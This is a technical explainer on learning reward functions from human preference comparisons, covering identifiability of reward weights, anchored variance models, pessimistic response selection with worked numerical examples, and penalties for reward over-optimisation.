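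Information about the weights is useful only if it could change a decision. *Top-two Thompson sampling* therefore chooses two options that could each be best. It draws a reward from the posterior, finds the best option under it, and then draws again until a different option comes out best. If the available responses have features (2, 0) and (0, 2), the draws will disagree about which is better, and comparing the two gives information about the unknown difference between the weights. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues build on this idea for agents that act over several steps. Their algorithm starts from existing comparisons, which may come from a rater of limited competence, and keeps a posterior over both the reward and the environment's behaviour. They prove a bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best one, and report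 that an approximate version outperformed existing methods in simulations and image generation.

### Ambiguities that need other data

Absolute judgements can reveal a constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt, which no choice of pairs can do. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model that gives each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s across people, as distributional preference learning does. Comparisons leave the zero point of r and the common scale of r and s undetermined.

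They add two thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂, which might stand for "acceptable" and "good". The chance that someone places the response above threshold k is q_k = Φ((r − τ_k)/s). Let z_k be the point at which the cumulative normal curve equals q_k. The two equations then give

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and 84% of people call a response at least acceptable while 16% call it good. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so s = 1 and r = 1. If the figures were 93% and 69%, then z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = 0.5, so s = 2 and r = 3.

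Labels for single responses can also help to separate the reward for sources from the reward for length. Each label depends on the response's own features, so labels for short and long answers without sources give evidence about length alone. This works only if people apply the thresholds in the same way across prompts and are similarly strict. Fang and colleagues took their labels from other reward models or language-model judges and placed the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. The zero point therefore depends on another model's scores and on which responses were in the dataset.

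Signals of preference strength resolve a different ambiguity. Error-free comparisons could not show whether safety was better than the earlier gamble on losing 10 or winning a prize. If people choose the prize over safety faster than they choose safety over the loss, the reward gap between the prize and safety is probably larger than the gap between safety and the loss, which would make the gamble worth taking. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by strength determines the reward function except for its zero point and unit.

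Their method can also use agreement between annotators as the strength signal. To check that the signal mattered, they shuffled the simulated response times, and the improvement over an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit disappeared. Real response times also depend on text length and task difficulty. Even perfect strength signals on (1, 1) pairs would depend only on the sum of the two weights.

Choices in a second environment can separate rewards that look the same in the first. For the courier on the bridge, rewards of 4 and 0 for arriving early and late fit the original choices just as well as −96 and 100. If the chance of arriving early rises to 60% and the courier's choices show that the bridge is now worth 2.4, only 4 and 0 fit both observations. In the framework of Skalse and colleagues, combining two kinds of data rules out every change to the reward except those that would alter neither.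 They also prove that anything calculated from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data, so a better algorithm can't substitute for new observations.

| Additional data | What they can determine | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that vary sources and length separately | The difference between the two weights | Each prompt's constant |
| Labels against two thresholds | The level and unit, measured by the thresholds | Whether people apply the thresholds consistently |
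| The order of preference strengths | The relative sizes of reward gaps | The zero point and unit |
| Choices in several environments | Rewards that differ in at least one of them | Changes that no environment reveals |

### Deciding between two responses

Sometimes a developer has to choose before collecting any of these data. Suppose that, after the 1,000 comparisons of sources and length, a language model generates two responses. Response A has features (2, 0), with twice as many sources as usual and no extra words. Response B has features (1, 1). A's reward is 2θ₁, which equals the sum of the two weights plus their difference, while B's reward is the sum. Both rewards have a mean of 1.38, but the standard deviation is 1.42 for A and 0.08 for B.

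A developer who maximises the posterior mean is indifferent between them. A more cautious developer could rank responses by a lower bound,

θ̂·φ − k√(φᵀCφ),

the mean reward minus k standard deviations. This is also the lowest reward that φ gets from any weight vector in the posterior's central ellipsoid, the region where (θ − θ̂)ᵀC⁻¹(θ − θ̂) ≤ k². The lower bound is therefore a worst case over a limited set of rewards. A stricter worst case ignores the posterior's shape and considers every weight vector that fits the choices.

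| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 1.38 | 1.38 | Either |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −0.03 | 1.30 | B |
| Worst case, any weights that fit | No lower limit | 1.39 | B |
| Worst case, neither weight negative | 0 | 1.39 | B |

Maximising the posterior mean reward is well justified if the prior and the choice model are right. The expected reward of the chosen response is then exactly its posterior mean, even if the developer picked it from thousands of candidates, and subtracting a penalty for uncertainty can only lower the expected reward. The case for caution is that developers often choose the prior for convenience and the choice model is often wrong, so the mean may be far too high for unusual responses, which a search over many candidates tends to find.

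### Measuring rewards against a reference

One problem with the penalty is that it depends on an arbitrary zero point. Subtracting a fixed vector v from every response's features leaves the feature differences unchanged, so the posterior over the weights θ stays the same. But every reward falls by θ·v, and since θ is uncertain, the rewards' standard deviations change too.

| Zero point | Score for A, minus one standard deviation | Score for B, minus one standard deviation | Choice |
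|---|---|---|---|
| Features (0, 0) | −0.03 | 1.30 | B |
| Response A | 0 | −1.41 | A |
| Response B | −1.41 | 0 | B |

With A as the reference, the uncertainty about the weight difference counts against B, and the choice reverses. The penalty is meaningful only if the reference is a real alternative, such as the response the current model would give. The developer then chooses the response they can most confidently call an improvement on the current one.

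Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, include such a reference vector in their analysis. Their example is two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing the two gives no information about the first weight, so a penalty measured from zero can be arbitrarily large for both. Using the second response as the reference removes the first feature and leaves uncertainty only about the gap between them.

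Using a separate reward interval for each response loses this advantage. *RewardUQ* calculates the highest plausible chance that one response is preferred by comparing its upper reward bound with the other's lower bound. For two responses that both have features (2, 0), one-standard-deviation bounds would give a range from 6% to 94%, although under the model the chance is exactly 50% whatever the reward weights are.

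### A guarantee for pessimism

Zhu and colleagues prove that a cautious rule can succeed where the maximum-likelihood reward fails. They assume that the reward is linear in d known features and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Let Σ be the average of ΔφΔφᵀ over n comparisons, and let u be the average features of a policy's responses minus the reference v. The cautious rule scores a policy by

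θ̂·u − f√(uᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u),

where f = C√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²). Here C is a constant, B limits the length of the true weight vector, λ is a small regularisation term, and γ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in the region that this penalty covers, so the score never exceeds the policy's true value relative to the reference.

The rest of the proof is short. The chosen policy's true value is at least its score, and its score is at least the best policy's score, since the rule picks the highest. Its shortfall is therefore at most the gap between the best policy's true value and the best policy's score. This gap is no more than

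2f√(u*ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u*),

where u* is the value of u for the best policy.

The coverage condition requires the square root to stay bounded. The comparisons must be informative about how the best policy differs from the reference, but they need not be informative about other policies. With a suitable λ, the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If u* points partly along a null direction, the bound stops shrinking no matter how many comparisons are added. The bound is also loose when people have strong preferences. If reward gaps can reach 5, γ is 0.0066 instead of the 0.25 it would be for options with equal rewards, and the same precision takes about 1,400 times as many comparisons.

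To show that maximum likelihood can fail, Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four options and true weights of (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Option | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

People compare options 1 and 2 many times, and options 2 and 3 only once. Option 2 has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, the maximum-likelihood weight on the first feature is positive, so the developer picks option 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 compared with option 4. More comparisons of options 1 and 2 don't reduce this risk. A cautious developer who measures values relative to option 3 penalises options 1 and 2 heavily, because their values depend on one comparison. Option 4's value depends only on the second feature, whose weight the developer can estimate well from the other comparisons.

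Maximising the posterior mean under a standard Gaussian prior would fail in the same 27% of cases. This is consistent with the argument for using the mean, which concerns average performance when the true weights come from the prior, whereas the theorem concerns one fixed set of weights, which may be unfavourable.

The guarantee also depends on the reference. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, but here that is option 2's, and the method would fail. Option 4 would get a large penalty because it differs from option 2 in the first feature, while option 1 would get a small one. The cautious developer would still choose one of the two worst options, however often people compared them.

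### Uncertainty penalties and over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation of learned rewards in 2022. Ensemble methods studied in 2023 reduced it by penalising disagreement between reward models, but did not eliminate errors that all the models shared.

Later work surveyed in *RewardUQ* used uncertainty in other ways. Some researchers discarded responses with uncertain rewards, others trained for the worst case, and others generated many responses and kept the one with the best cautious score. Most of these studies used one measure of uncertainty without comparing it with alternatives. In *RewardUQ*'s tests, the size and initialisation of the base model affected performance more than the choice of method. A penalty for uncertainty may therefore perform poorly because the uncertainty was badly estimated, or well because the base model was better.

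Duan and colleagues argue that over-optimisation arises because the reward model depends on dense features that mix quality with length or style, and that penalties reduce the effects without removing this cause. Their sparse Bayesian reward model, presented at ICML 2026, substantially reduced over-optimisation in their experiments. It also ranked held-out pairs more accurately, so the improvement could come entirely from better average reward estimates rather than from the posterior's width.

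Fang and colleagues' anchored model improved results on four datasets in which annotators often disagree, both in reinforcement learning and when choosing the best of several responses. The model's variance measures disagreement between people, so penalising high variance protects those who strongly dislike a response that others enjoy. The penalty would not protect against a response whose features nobody has compared, unless the model happened to give that response a high variance.

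A stronger test would apply the same penalty with the uncertainty estimates shuffled among the responses, as Kaufmann and colleagues did with response times. If the shuffled penalty worked equally well, the benefit would come from weakening the reward signal in general. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model already has a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues see their theory as support for that penalty because it keeps responses close to those the data cover. But it restricts changes that the comparisons clearly support as well as changes for which they provide no evidence.

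### The cost of caution

A cautious rule avoids good options that nobody has compared. If people value only sources, response A is worth 2.77 and response B 1.39, so choosing B loses half the available reward. More comparisons of the same kind would never correct this, because A's uncertainty lies along a null direction. The problem can also sustain itself, because a model that produces only well-covered responses supplies only familiar pairs for the next round of comparisons.

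Developers can avoid this by being cautious when they deploy a model and exploratory when they collect data. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the pair with the largest value of Δφᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δφ, which is the square of the quantity the cautious rule penalises. In the example, this favours comparing A with B directly, since they differ by (1, −1).

The developer can calculate the value of that comparison from the posterior. Knowing the weights exactly would raise the expected reward by 0.56, because the developer could pick whichever response is better. After a single choice between A and B, the expected gap is 0.73 in favour of the chosen response. If the developer then picks the response with the higher mean, the expected gain is 0.36, nearly two thirds of the value of knowing the weights. Under the one-deviation rule, the developer would still reject A after one choice in its favour,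 because the standard deviation of the gap is 1.21. After two such choices, the expected gap is 1.14 and the standard deviation is 1.10, so the developer would accept A.
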